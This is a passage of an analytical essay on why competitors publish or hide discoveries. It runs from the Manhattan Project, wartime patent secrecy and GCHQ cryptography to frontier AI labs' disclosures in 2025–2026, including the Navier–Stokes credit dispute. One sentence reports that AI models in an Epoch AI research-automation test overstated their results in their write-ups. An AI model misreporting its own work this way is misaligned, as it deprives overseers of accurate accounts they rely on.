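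Smyth, in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the American government's 1945 history of the bomb, tentatively gives only one reason, an American letter published in the *Physical Review*. Weart's longer list is more convincing because it draws on the participants' letters and recollections. Most of the reasons on it would be familiar to a company racing its competitors.

Szilard argued that Columbia should stay silent even if Joliot published, because it could then read Joliot's results while Joliot could not read Columbia's, an advantage Celera later had over the public genome project. But Columbia gave up on secrecy and released its papers. On 22 April Joliot's team published an estimate that each fission released between three and four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but the estimate convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Scientists in Britain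 and Germany alerted their governments, and both countries began official research.

### The last steps that physicists published

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but American journals kept publishing. Szilard held back his own paper on how to build a reactor, then asked Fermi to withhold a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons. A reactor needs a material that slows neutrons without absorbing them, so the measurement meant that ordinary carbon would work. Fermi lost his temper, but a senior colleague, George Pegram, eventually asked him to keep the result secret.

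German scientists later measured carbon themselves and wrongly concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons. They turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, but never obtained enough. Weart thinks publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

Other findings still got out. In June 1940 the *Physical Review* published the discovery of neptunium, the first step towards making plutonium for a bomb. Its discoverers had not seen the connection with fission. Physicists as far away as Britain protested. By then Gregory Breit, a physicist on a committee of the National Research Council, was writing to ask journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. His committee would decide which to hold back, and expected to publish those later with their original dates so that the authors got credit.

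The editors agreed, and within weeks the committee controlled what American physicists published on fission, without government involvement. According to Smyth, the arrangement was still nominally in force in June 1945, although by then most physicists had joined war work and had little to submit.

Weart lists the discoveries that led to the bomb, most of which appear here.

| Discovery | Date | Did physicists publish it? |
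|---|---|---|
| Neutrons can split uranium | December 1938 | Yes |
| Each fission releases two or three neutrons | March 1939 | Yes |
| The rare form uranium-235 is the one that splits | March 1939 | Yes |
| A reactor can sustain itself with the right material to slow neutrons | June 1939 to February 1940 | No |
| Carbon is a suitable material | Spring 1940 | No |
| A reactor can make plutonium | Spring 1940 | No |
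| Enough uranium-235 for a bomb can be separated | Spring 1940 | No |

Physicists published the early steps and hid the later ones, as Alder does in the coin-toss race. But the war began partway through these steps. Ernest Lawrence, a leading physicist at Berkeley, told Breit he would have opposed the censorship six months earlier but accepted it because the country was practically at war. Closeness did matter to the French, who published in 1939 partly because a bomb seemed distant. We cannot tell from the record whether American physicists would have stopped publishing in peacetime as the bomb came within reach.

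### What the silence gave away

Soviet scientists followed the open literature closely. In February 1941, *About Necessity to Organize Activities in the Use of Atomic Energy* (Maslov, 1941) urged the Soviet defence commissar to take up uranium research, relying on recent papers mostly published abroad. A year later, the physicist Georgy Flyorov searched foreign journals for work on fission and found that nobody in Britain, the United States or Germany had published any for two years, according to the Linda Hall Library. Flyorov concluded from the lack of papers that these countries were secretly working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin in April 1942 to say that the Soviet Union needed its own programme.

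The inference works because physicists had been publishing so much. Silence reveals less when a company has always been quiet. Suppose Birch thinks there is a 20% chance that Alder has a secret project. If Alder has one, there is a 90% chance that its researchers publish nothing on the subject for two years. If it doesn't, the chance is only 5%, because they write about it regularly. After two silent years, Birch should put the chance of a secret project at 82%. If Alder's researchers rarely wrote about the subject, so that two silent years had a 60% chance even without a project, Birch's estimate should rise only to 27%.

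Flyorov's reasoning was sound, but it may not have changed much. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov*, it is unclear whether Stalin ever saw the letter. Rudolf Peierls, who had worked on the bomb in Britain, doubted in The New York Review of Books that the letter would have been enough. Soviet intelligence had obtained a secret British report concluding that a bomb was feasible, and also knew of a German project. In September 1941, seven months before Flyorov wrote to Stalin, a spy in London had confirmed Britain's decision to build a bomb, according to the Carnegie Corporation (1995). The Americans' silence hid their methods from people who read the journals, but those readers could still infer that a project existed, and spies could learn about both.

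### Publishing after the victory

The Soviet project stayed small until the United States dropped the bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945. Stalin then ordered a crash programme. Six days after Hiroshima, the American government released Smyth's history, now known as the Smyth Report, which explained the physics of the bomb and the main ways of producing the material for one. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, wrote in the foreword that the report contained everything that could be released, so scientists who had worked on the bomb now knew what they could talk about. He warned that anyone who disclosed more without permission faced severe penalties.

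The report left out implosion, the technique of using explosives to squeeze a plutonium core until it detonates. The government published the principle and withheld part of the manufacturing method, as Bell Labs did with the transistor. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the project who spied for Moscow, had already described the plutonium bomb in detail that June. Soviet scientists checked everything because they could not be sure his information was reliable.

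The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after the crash programme began. Peierls notes that the Americans had taken about as long, with a much larger industrial base and no war damage. He credits the Soviet team's own work, its knowledge that a bomb was possible, and its use of espionage and the Smyth Report to choose between methods. Nobody can say how many months that knowledge, the espionage and the report each saved.

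Holloway's *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* recounts that Moscow, by contrast, announced nothing about its own success until President Truman revealed three weeks later that the Americans had detected the explosion. Moscow's silence fits Kocourek's model, in which the second firm to succeed keeps quiet to avoid spurring the first. The news did spur the Americans. Supporters of a hydrogen bomb argued that the Soviet Union might be ahead, and in January 1950 Truman decided to pursue one. Holloway writes that this decision and the later American tests made the Soviet effort more urgent.

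### When a state shows a secret weapon

A secret weapon may win a battle, but it can't deter an enemy who doesn't know it exists. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimetr to launch its missiles even if an attack had killed its leaders. It kept the system secret for some time, during which Perimetr could not deter an attack. Political scientists have tried to work out when a state will give up secrecy to deter its enemies.

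In *Conceal or Reveal?*, Brendan Green and Austin Long study what they call clandestine capabilities, which lose much of their value once the enemy finds a countermeasure. One example is a way of exploiting a flaw that the enemy could repair if it knew about it. Green and Long argue that a state is more likely to reveal such a capability if the state could duplicate it and the enemy might be unable to counter it. Most earlier scholars thought that states had little reason to reveal these capabilities.

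For example, suppose a war would do a state 1,000 units of harm, or 400 if its secret weapon works. While the weapon stays secret, the chance of war is 10%, so the expected harm is 40. If the state reveals the weapon and the enemy cannot counter it, the chance of war halves and the expected harm falls to 20. If the enemy does counter it, the weapon neither works nor deters, and the expected harm rises to 100. The state should reveal the weapon only if the chance of a countermeasure is below 25%. If there is an even chance that the state could replace a countered weapon with one just as good, the limit rises to 50%.

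American stealth aircraft, which radar could barely detect, fit the argument about countermeasures. Mahnken's *Selective Disclosure* (2020) reports that American intelligence concluded in 1985 that Soviet air defences would remain vulnerable to them for at least another decade. In 1986 the defence secretary kept the F-117, a stealth attack aircraft, out of a raid on Libya to avoid revealing it. The Pentagon showed it to the public in November 1988, when it had been in service for five years.

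But other motives also affected the timing. The government had first announced in August 1980, before the F-117 had flown, that it was working on stealth. It wanted to answer critics of its decision to cancel another bomber, and the project would soon need a budget too large to hide. A project can become harder to conceal as it nears completion because it costs more and involves more people, and the race models leave out this reason for disclosure.

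*Correspondence* (Allison, Herzog and colleagues, 2020) covers a debate about a further danger raised by Green and Long's critics, that revealing a capability could help the technology spread, as in a civilian spillover. Even an enemy that cannot counter a weapon may learn to build one.

Mahnken is more interested in disclosure that provokes an enemy. A state might reveal or exaggerate a weapon to make the enemy spend money defending against it. Mahnken suggests asking how much the enemy cares about the weapon, how its bureaucracy will react, how quickly and at what cost it could respond, and how soon the revealing state could make its next move. After the F-117 entered service, the Soviet Union raised its air defence budget by 8% a year.

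In the Homing Overlay Experiment of 1983–84, the United States tested an interceptor meant to destroy incoming nuclear missiles, and planned to deceive Moscow about the results. If the interceptor came close to the target without hitting it, the test's directors would blow up the target to make it look like a hit. The first three interceptors missed by too much for the trick to work. For the fourth test, the directors removed the explosives but illuminated the target to make it easier to find, and the interceptor hit it. The Pentagon later dropped the deception programme, partly because exposure would have damaged the reputation of American technology.

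Soviet leaders took American missile defence seriously, according to the Soviet ambassador Anatoly Dobrynin. But President Reagan was also promoting it heavily in public, so their concern doesn't show that the rigged test deceived them.

### Inventions that the government ordered secret

During the Second World War the American government also imposed secrecy on private inventors. A law of July 1940 let the Patent Office suspend a patent application and order the applicant to keep the invention secret. From 1941, anyone who disobeyed could lose the patent, be fined $10,000 and go to prison for up to two years. The applicant could offer the invention to the government but could not appeal the order.

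In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, Gross (2022) estimates that the office issued about 11,200 of these orders, covering roughly one in 25 applications. Their subjects included radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber. The office lifted some early, mostly in 1945, and cancelled the rest on 30 November of that year, except for fewer than 800 that mostly concerned nuclear energy.

Gross measured the effect of secrecy on later inventions by counting how often later patents cited the secret ones. Officials had picked out the more important inventions for secrecy, so simply comparing secret patents with others would be misleading. Gross instead used the fact that most secrecy orders ended on the same day. An invention from 1940 had usually been secret for years by then, and one from early 1945 for only months. Gross compared each secret patent with others in the same technical class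 and year to see whether the gap in citations changed with the length of secrecy.

Gross found that, among patents whose owners did no research for the government's wartime science office, secret applications from 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to be cited later than those from 1940. In another of Gross's estimates, secret patents filed in 1945 received roughly 1.65 times as many citations as those filed in 1940. There was no detectable effect for the office's own contractors, who could get permission to share secret inventions with military suppliers. The lost citations would have come mainly from inventions filed three or four years after the secret ones. Inventors eventually returned to the ideas, so secrecy seems to have delayed this work rather than ended it.

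The orders also changed what companies worked on. Companies that received many orders tended to stop patenting in the affected fields, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. It was strongest for small companies and those without government research contracts. Gross searched the catalogues of the chemical company Du Pont for chemical terms that had first appeared in patent titles. The catalogues contained about 10% of the terms from ordinary patents, but almost none of those from secret patents in 1944 and 1946.

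The orders appear to have kept the inventions out of print. Until 1945, new words from the titles of secret patents were no more common in other patents or in books than words from ordinary patents. Use of the words from secret patents jumped that year. This test can detect only public leaks, because a spy could have copied a secret application without the words appearing in any book. Gross also left the atomic bomb patents out of the study. The results therefore show that compulsory secrecy kept inventions from the public and other American inventors, but not that it kept them from foreign governments.

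### A secret that outsiders found for themselves

Even a kept secret loses its value if somebody else makes the same discovery. In 1970 James Ellis, of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, proved that two people could in principle exchange coded messages without first agreeing on a secret key. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973, and another colleague, Malcolm Williamson, found a second in 1974. GCHQ kept all three results secret.

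Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, two researchers in California, published the general idea in 1976, along with a method equivalent to Williamson's. In 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT found essentially the same method as Cocks. This public-key cryptography now protects much of internet traffic. GCHQ did not admit until 1997 that it had made these discoveries first.

GCHQ's success stayed secret for more than two decades, but outsiders found its methods only two to four years after it did. They took about six years to find the general idea, then only about another year to find Cocks's method. GCHQ got no patent and, until 1997, no public credit, while MIT patented the method its researchers had found.

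One case can't show how long secrets typically last, and secrets come to light more easily when an outsider makes the same discovery, as happened here. Gross mentions two wartime patent applications for cryptographic inventions that remained secret until 2000. Historians can't count the discoveries that governments are still hiding, so their estimates of how long secrets last are probably too short.

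### Where the comparison with AI companies fails

A frontier developer cannot imprison an employee who takes a training method to a competitor. The government could, but American secrecy orders apply to patent applications, and a developer that relies on trade secrets may never file one. Breit's voluntary censorship is closer to what companies could arrange among themselves. It succeeded when the country was preparing for war and a few journals controlled what physicists could publish. AI companies can publish on their own websites, and a single company's refusal can undo an agreement, as Joliot's did.

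Companies also need customers. The F-117 was useful to the air force for five years before the public knew about it, but a developer earns nothing from customers on a model it hides. The comparison works better for a model that a developer uses only for its own research. Such a model can speed up the company's work while hidden, so the company can benefit from keeping it secret for as long as the company leads.

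Mahnken's reasons for provoking a rival mostly do not apply to AI developers. The Soviet Union spent money on air defences that it might otherwise have spent on offensive weapons, which suited the United States. But if a developer's announcement leads a competitor to spend more on training, the competitor's models get better. The developer would gain only if it could get its rival to spend money on research that fails.

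Because competing developers work in similar ways, a secret technique is likely to stay exclusive for less time than GCHQ's did. Developers can also act on much weaker evidence than Flyorov had, as OpenAI did with the Navier–Stokes problem. And no event in AI would end the race as clearly as Hiroshima ended the race for the first atomic bomb. The American government published the Smyth Report after it had won, but a developer that expects its rivals to keep competing may never think it safe to publish.

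## What have frontier AI developers published and withheld as their models advanced?

AI companies once published their methods almost as freely as universities do. In 2017 Google researchers published a paper describing the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it. When OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in 2020, it still reported the model's size and the mixture of text used to train it.

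OpenAI's March 2023 technical report on GPT-4 gave the model's test scores but left out its size, hardware, training data and training method. In the report, OpenAI cited both competition and safety as reasons. Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more pressing reason at the time. In May 2023, Google's report on PaLM 2 also left out the model's size.

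### Papers that DeepMind held back

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. The newspaper's sources were seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to TNW's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). DeepMind now held "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months before release, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes one researcher as saying, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now."

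An embargo lets researchers eventually claim credit for a method while delaying competitors' access to it. If a typical technique stays exclusive for about four months, judging roughly by the lag of open-weight models, a six-month embargo ends after most of the technique's competitive value is gone.

DeepMind also held back papers that contained no new training method. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that these included work showing that Google's own models performed worse than expected or exposing weaknesses in OpenAI's models. The results about Google's models would have embarrassed the company. Publishing the weaknesses in OpenAI's models might have helped OpenAI fix them, but it could also have started a dispute between the companies.

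DeepMind introduced the restrictions when investors worried that Google had lost its early lead to OpenAI. In the coin-toss race, the leader has the most to lose by publishing, so DeepMind's change fits that example poorly if Google was behind. It fits better if DeepMind still had methods that OpenAI lacked, which is possible for a company that trails in sales.

### Counting what companies disclose

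Researchers at Stanford and other universities compile the broadest measure of what AI companies disclose about their models. For *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, published in December 2025, Wan, Klyman and colleagues scored 13 companies on 100 questions about how they build their models, what the models can do and how people use them. The average score was about 41, down from 58 in 2024. Anthropic scored 46, Google 41 and OpenAI 35. Companies were especially secretive about training data and computing, which a competitor would need to know to copy a model.

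The drop in the average score from 58 to 41 is not a reliable measure of growing secrecy, because the researchers changed many of the questions between the two editions and scored several companies for the first time, including xAI, which got only 14. The average had also risen from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024 while models were improving quickly, so secrecy did not simply grow with capability.

IBM scored 95. It sells AI to other businesses, which want to know what they are buying, and it doesn't compete to build the most capable model. Its score shows that a company can make money from AI and still be open about how it trains its models, at least when it isn't competing at the frontier.

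*Negligible participation in the scientific literature of AI unicorn startups*, a preprint from July 2026, counts scientific papers by 317 AI "unicorns", private companies worth at least $1 billion. More than half had never published a paper or preprint, according to a report by Celina Zhao quoted on the blog Roughly Daily. OpenAI received a large share of the group's citations.

That concentration makes the study a poor guide to frontier developers. Most of the 317 companies do not train frontier models, and many sell products that involved little original research. The count also omits blog posts and technical reports, where frontier developers now announce much of their work, so it would miss every company announcement from the autumn of 2026 described below, including a solution to one of the most famous problems in mathematics. A count of papers to date also cannot show whether a company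 became more secretive as its models improved.

### Why followers give their models away

Many models from Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba are open-weight, meaning the companies have released the weights, the numbers a model learns in training. In January 2025, DeepSeek also published a paper explaining how it trained its R1 model to reason, a technique OpenAI had not disclosed.

A follower risks less by publishing than a leader does. Suppose Alder has four steps left and Birch has five, and Birch has just completed a step that Alder completed earlier. If Birch publishes its method, Alder usually learns nothing new. Alder gains a step only if Birch found a different method that Alder can add to its own. Birch's chance of winning then falls from 36.3% to 22.7%. If the probability of that is one in four, publishing lowers Birch's chance of winning by 3.4 percentage points on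 average. Alder's chance would fall by 13.7 points if it published its own latest step. If the prize is worth 100 and the benefit from publishing is worth 12, Birch publishes and Alder doesn't.

The example leaves out other followers, who would also learn from Birch. But it fits what DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in July 2024. Liang argued that keeping a technology closed gives only a temporary advantage, that the company loses little by publishing, and that engineers find it rewarding when others build on their work.

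Followers have other reasons to release weights. A foreign customer who would not send data to a Chinese company may be willing to run a Chinese model on its own computers. American export controls limit Chinese developers' supply of advanced chips, so they also benefit when other companies supply the computing power to run their models. A free model also puts pressure on the leader's prices.

If followers are open because they are behind, they should become more secretive as they catch up. Alibaba's releases hint at this. In September 2025 it kept the weights of its largest model, Qwen3-Max, private while continuing to release those of smaller models. OpenAI, already a leader, made a similar split in August 2025, when it released two open-weight models two days before launching the more capable GPT-5 as a closed product.

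Developers can also release a model's weights without disclosing how they made it. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba had all released weights, but they scored 32, 31 and 26 on the transparency index, all below OpenAI. A rival can study and distil such a model, but the weights don't contain a list of the training data or a record of which experiments failed.

### Navier–Stokes: a rumour and 88 hours

Developers have been much more open about what their models can do. The clearest cases are in mathematics, where a developer can easily publish a proof without revealing how it trained the model that found it.

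The Navier–Stokes problem is whether a smoothly moving fluid can reach infinite speed in a finite time, at which point the equations stop working. It is one of seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. The Euler equations describe a fluid without viscosity, the internal friction that slows a fluid down. A fluid is "forced" if something outside pushes it smoothly. A breakdown in a forced fluid counts as an answer to the official Navier–Stokes problem, though Scientific American notes that many experts had imagined the problem without the force.

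The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic spent much of 2026 working on the Euler equations with the help of several AI models. Buckmaster describes this as a personal collaboration, not an Anthropic project. The table combines Buckmaster's dates with those in OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Buckmaster and Alpöge | OpenAI |
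|---|---|---|
| 15 August | Find a breakdown in the forced Euler equations | |
| 22 August | Verify the proof with Lean, a program that checks proofs | |
| 28 August | | Begins training a new internal model |
| 1 September | | Hears a rumour that someone has solved two Millennium problems, and starts an attempt on all the open ones |
| 3 September | Buckmaster tells an OpenAI mathematician that the pair will publish soon | Asks for details the same day, to avoid competing |
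| 5 September | | Its agents solve the forced Navier–Stokes problem |
| 6 September | Buckmaster speaks to OpenAI twice | Completes its Lean check and proposes a coordinated release |
| 7 September | Publish the Euler result | |
| 8 September | | Publishes the Navier–Stokes result |

The rumour was wrong, because the pair had solved the forced Euler problem, which is not a Millennium problem. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman admitted starting the work after hearing that Anthropic's models had solved a major problem. "We were curious if ours could do it too," Altman wrote.

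OpenAI gave different groups of agents different versions of each problem. It also gave them some easier problems, including the unforced Euler problem, which nearly 100 agents solved in about 50 hours. Because of that result, the company moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and showed them the Euler solution. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents working at once. Staff used OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them to the others. The agents found the solution about 88 hours after the first of them started, and the Lean check took another 17 hours. OpenAI executives said the cost was in the millions of dollars.

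Buckmaster and Alpöge published about 12 hours before OpenAI, according to Quanta Magazine. They had meant to publish a readable paper together with a checked proof, but Buckmaster says outside pressure made them publish early, and he apologised for the quality of the Euler paper in particular. Hill and Stein found the same effect among structural biologists, who finished important projects faster and did them less well.

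### Two accounts of who deserved the credit

Buckmaster suspected that OpenAI had learned more than the rumour. Almost nobody else was trying to break the Navier–Stokes equations with a smooth force, and Buckmaster did not think a model would arrive at that approach within days from the problem statement alone. The pair had also put their drafts into Codex throughout the project. Buckmaster did not claim to know whether OpenAI had used them.

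Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher who took part in the talks, denied that the pair's work had influenced the result. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that OpenAI's Euler proof used a totally different method from theirs, according to Bubeck, but that its Navier–Stokes proof used a similar one. Altman thought the approaches looked different. OpenAI says nobody there saw the pair's work before its release and that it accessed no specific user data. It could not rule out that "de-identified data" from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models, though it thought this unlikely.

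They also disagree about what happened in private. Buckmaster says that Bubeck twice asked to have Alpöge's name removed from the work because Alpöge was employed by Anthropic, and that Bubeck replied "Why would you ruin your career?" when warned that Buckmaster would go public. In TNW's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*, Bubeck says the authorship discussion was about a proposed rewrite of OpenAI's own proof, with Buckmaster as lead author, and that including an Anthropic employee as an author would have been inappropriate. Bubeck apologised for the career remark and says OpenAI had wanted to recognise the pair's priority from the start. Nobody independent has checked either account.

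OpenAI's own account establishes that the rumour helped to trigger the attempt. Suppose an attempt costs a company $5 million and success would bring $20 million worth of publicity. The company should try only if it puts its chance of success above 25%. A rumour that raises its estimate from 10% to 40% changes the decision, even if the rumour is false. OpenAI's other stated reason for trying was its much stronger model, so it might have attempted the same problems a few weeks later even without the rumour.

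There is less evidence that outside news guided the solution. The official problem mentions external forces, so agents working through its versions would have tried them without a tip. That explains why they considered a forced fluid, but not why their method resembled the pair's. OpenAI says its own Euler result led the agents to Navier–Stokes. The company could settle much of this by releasing the agents' logs.

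In Choi's model, one firm's success encourages another, and AI agents greatly speed up this effect. Soviet scientists knew after Hiroshima that an atomic bomb was possible, but they still needed four years to build one. OpenAI could act on a rumour within about a day and had a proof by the end of the week. A company that wants to keep a mathematical result to itself while it writes the paper must now also hide that the result exists.

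### Two proofs on one day

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 372 more results at once, on the recommendation of an advisory group of mathematicians (Aaronson, 2026, *The Mathocalypse*). They included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely a computer can approximate the answers to certain hard problems. The file containing that proof is dated 23 September, so OpenAI apparently held it for about two weeks.

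On 23 November Anthropic released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. The problem had been open since the late 1970s. OpenAI released its own proof later the same day. The problem concerns two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. The number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the determinant grows fairly slowly as the grid gets larger. Both companies proved that the number needed for the permanent cannot grow this slowly.

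Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, compares the two results. For a grid with *n* rows, Anthropic proved that the number of operations grows at least as fast as an exponential of (log *n*)^(4/3), and OpenAI proved the same with the power 5/4. Both proofs settle the question because a power above 1 rules out a shortcut, but Anthropic's sets a higher minimum. Aaronson thought the techniques looked similar. 张 (2026), in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, a report in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, says the techniques differ at some key steps and puts the releases about four hours apart.

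OpenAI had probably found most or all of its proof before Anthropic published, since four hours would be very little time to find, write up and check such a proof, and OpenAI took about 105 hours on Navier–Stokes. Anthropic's release may have prompted OpenAI to publish that day, much as the threat of a competitor's filing hurried Alexander Graham Bell. But OpenAI may also have heard about Anthropic's work earlier, and the proofs don't show when either company began its work.

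Similar results can also appear together without a leak. Scientific American describes an earlier case in which two groups posted proofs of the same result in quantum cryptography on the same day. Both credited the main ideas to the same newly released OpenAI model. Anthropic and OpenAI use different models, but if those models become able to solve a problem at about the same time, both companies may solve it.

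A published proof brings credit and gives rivals convincing evidence of progress, since anyone can check it with Lean. But the check doesn't show how much human help the model had. Bubeck first told Alpöge that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof had needed "very little human input", but Buckmaster believed after the calls that a whole team had worked on it. OpenAI's later description of how it organised the agents gives competitors some useful ideas about running them, but almost none about training the model.

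### Could a rival rediscover a training method?

If AI can find a famous proof within days of a rumour, a company might expect its rivals to rediscover its training methods just as quickly. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI tested something close to this by asking AI models to invent a training method as good as a recent human-developed one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups.

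Two newer AI models already knew of the method and did better, but working alone as agents, they still did not fully solve the task. Race models such as Song and Zhao's, by contrast, assume that a rival can use a published method immediately.

Mathematics suits agents better than research on training methods because Lean can check whether a proof is correct. A training method may need an expensive experiment to show whether it helps, and a gain in a small model may disappear in a large one. However, OpenAI spent millions of dollars on its mathematical effort and used a stronger model than any in Epoch AI's initial tests. A frontier developer would also have its own researchers work alongside the agents. The test therefore gives a low estimate of what a well-funded rival could do.

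For now, hiding a training method probably protects it for longer than hiding a proof does, which gives developers a good reason to publish mathematics and keep their training methods secret. That reason will weaken if models get better at research, because rivals will then find hidden methods sooner.

### Companies that published their own progress

Late in 2026 the two leading developers disclosed records, previously kept private, of how fast their models were improving. On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's first such record in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). It charts the perplexity of 13 OpenAI models, going back to GPT-3.5, on text they have not seen. The better a model predicts the text, the lower its perplexity. The chart describes the models after their first and longest stage of training, before OpenAI teaches them to reason or follow instructions.

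Outside researchers soon used OpenAI's figures to measure the change. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated that the logarithm of perplexity had fallen by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. The figures also included an internal model, so OpenAI was revealing some of its hidden capability.

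Pachocki acknowledged that the figures would give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but thought the need for shared safety measures outweighed this. The figures would do little to help a competitor build a model. Competitors could see how fast OpenAI was improving, but could not easily place their own models on the same scale because the test text came from OpenAI's own code. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, nevertheless thought the disclosure was a real sacrifice for OpenAI, and quoted the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who thanked the company for sharing more than Anthropic had.

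Anthropic had already published some internal figures that September in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covered the share of its AI research that AI performs, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. On 4 December, Anthropic added its own chart of prediction errors. Kaplan wrote that laboratories rarely share such data and that Anthropic was responding to OpenAI "in kind".

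In Kocourek's model, a firm never reveals its progress once a rival has done so, but Anthropic revealed its own within two weeks of a rival's disclosure. Kocourek's firms care only about winning, whereas both companies said they wanted common measures for pacing, which means deliberately slowing capability development so that safety work can keep up. The companies may also have expected rivals to know roughly where they stood from their released models, in which case rivals would have learned less from the charts.

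Anthropic showed how far its models had come but withheld much of the evidence about how it was speeding up. A month before Kaplan published the chart of that progress, the company redacted key evidence from METR's report on its research. METR kept the right to say that Anthropic had made redactions and to list the kinds of evidence affected, but found some of them hard to describe without revealing the information.

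### Other reasons for secrecy

Nobody has measured how close these companies are to a breakthrough, so their disclosure record cannot show that closeness made them more secretive about methods. Other explanations fit much of that record at least as well.

Commercialisation is the simplest explanation for this withholding. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's design four months after it launched ChatGPT, when its research had suddenly become the basis of a popular product. *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) links DeepMind's restrictions to a stronger focus on selling AI. A company that expected to sell AI for decades without ever reaching a breakthrough would have the same reason to keep its methods from competitors. The researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed mentioned competitive advantage more often than security.

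A related concern is that competitors can copy a released model by training their own on its outputs, a practice called distillation. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, but showed users only a summary of its reasoning, citing competitive advantage as one of several reasons. The full reasoning would have been valuable material for distillation. This risk arises as soon as a company lets the public use a model, regardless of how close the company is to a breakthrough.

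Fear of misuse is an older reason for withholding. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 because it feared that people would use it to produce misleading text, then released it that November. GPT-2 was weak by later standards, and OpenAI had no comparable product to protect. Fear of misuse explains withholding weights better than it explains hiding methods, since few criminals could afford to train a frontier model from a description. A hostile government could, so security against foreign states is also a plausible reason for hiding methods.

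The events of 2023 and 2025 show that a company can become secretive without being close to automated AI research. By the autumn of 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI had better reason to think they were close, they were disclosing more about their progress than before. Neither fact rules out that closeness affects what companies disclose about their methods. Anthropic's wish to avoid accelerating its rivals is what the coin-toss race predicts near the finish, but a company protecting an ordinary commercial lead would make the same redactions.

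A better test would follow one company's decisions over time. Researchers could compare how long DeepMind holds back papers on automating AI research with how long it holds back papers on subjects of similar commercial value that don't advance that goal. If closeness to a breakthrough affects disclosure, the delays should grow faster for the automation papers as DeepMind's models take over more of its research. The companies have the submission and release dates this test requires but have not published them.

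## Will AI developers share safety research when they are close to a breakthrough?

Safety research aims to make AI systems behave as intended and to measure and reduce the harm they can do. In its 2018 Charter, when it still published most of its research, OpenAI predicted that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future" but that sharing safety research would become more important.

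OpenAI did later publish less about its methods, though competition was at least as important a reason as safety. Whether developers will keep sharing safety research is harder to predict, because the term covers four kinds of work, and a rival would learn very different things from each: techniques that also make models more capable or cheaper to train, techniques that only reduce harm, findings that make a firm's own model look bad, and measurements of an unreleased model's capabilities.

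### Techniques that also make models more capable

The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare two answers from a model and pick the better one. A second model learns to predict their choices by giving each answer a score. The developer then trains the original model to write answers that score well.

Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published reinforcement learning from human feedback in 2017 as a way to give AI systems goals that are hard to write down as a formula. They tested it on simulated robots and video games. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred answers from a model with 1.3 billion weights trained this way to answers from GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The method then helped turn language models into chatbots such as ChatGPT, which brought in revenue and investment for more capability research. *On closed-door AI safety research*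 (2025), an essay on the forum LessWrong, uses the method as an example of work that nobody can neatly classify as safety or capability research.

If Alder publishes a technique like this, both firms' customers get better-behaved models, but Birch also gets closer to the finish. Suppose Alder leads the coin-toss race by one step, publishing brings it a benefit of 12, and there is an 80% chance that the technique moves Birch forward a full step. With four steps left, Alder publishes because its loss from helping Birch is 10.9, which is less than the benefit. With three left, the loss would be 12.5, so Alder hides the technique. It would have started hiding an ordinary training method two steps earlier. If the chance of helping Birch is below 48%, Alder publishes at every stage.

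Developers will therefore probably share less near a breakthrough, especially the techniques that raise capability most. But Alder may not know which techniques those are. Nobody could have been sure in 2017 that human feedback would make chatbots popular, and a firm that remembers this may be wary of publishing any technique that changes how a model learns. Scalable oversight helps people supervise AI on tasks they cannot easily check themselves. One reader of the LessWrong essay expected laboratories to withhold much of their work on it because it is also useful for capabilities.

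### Techniques that only reduce harm

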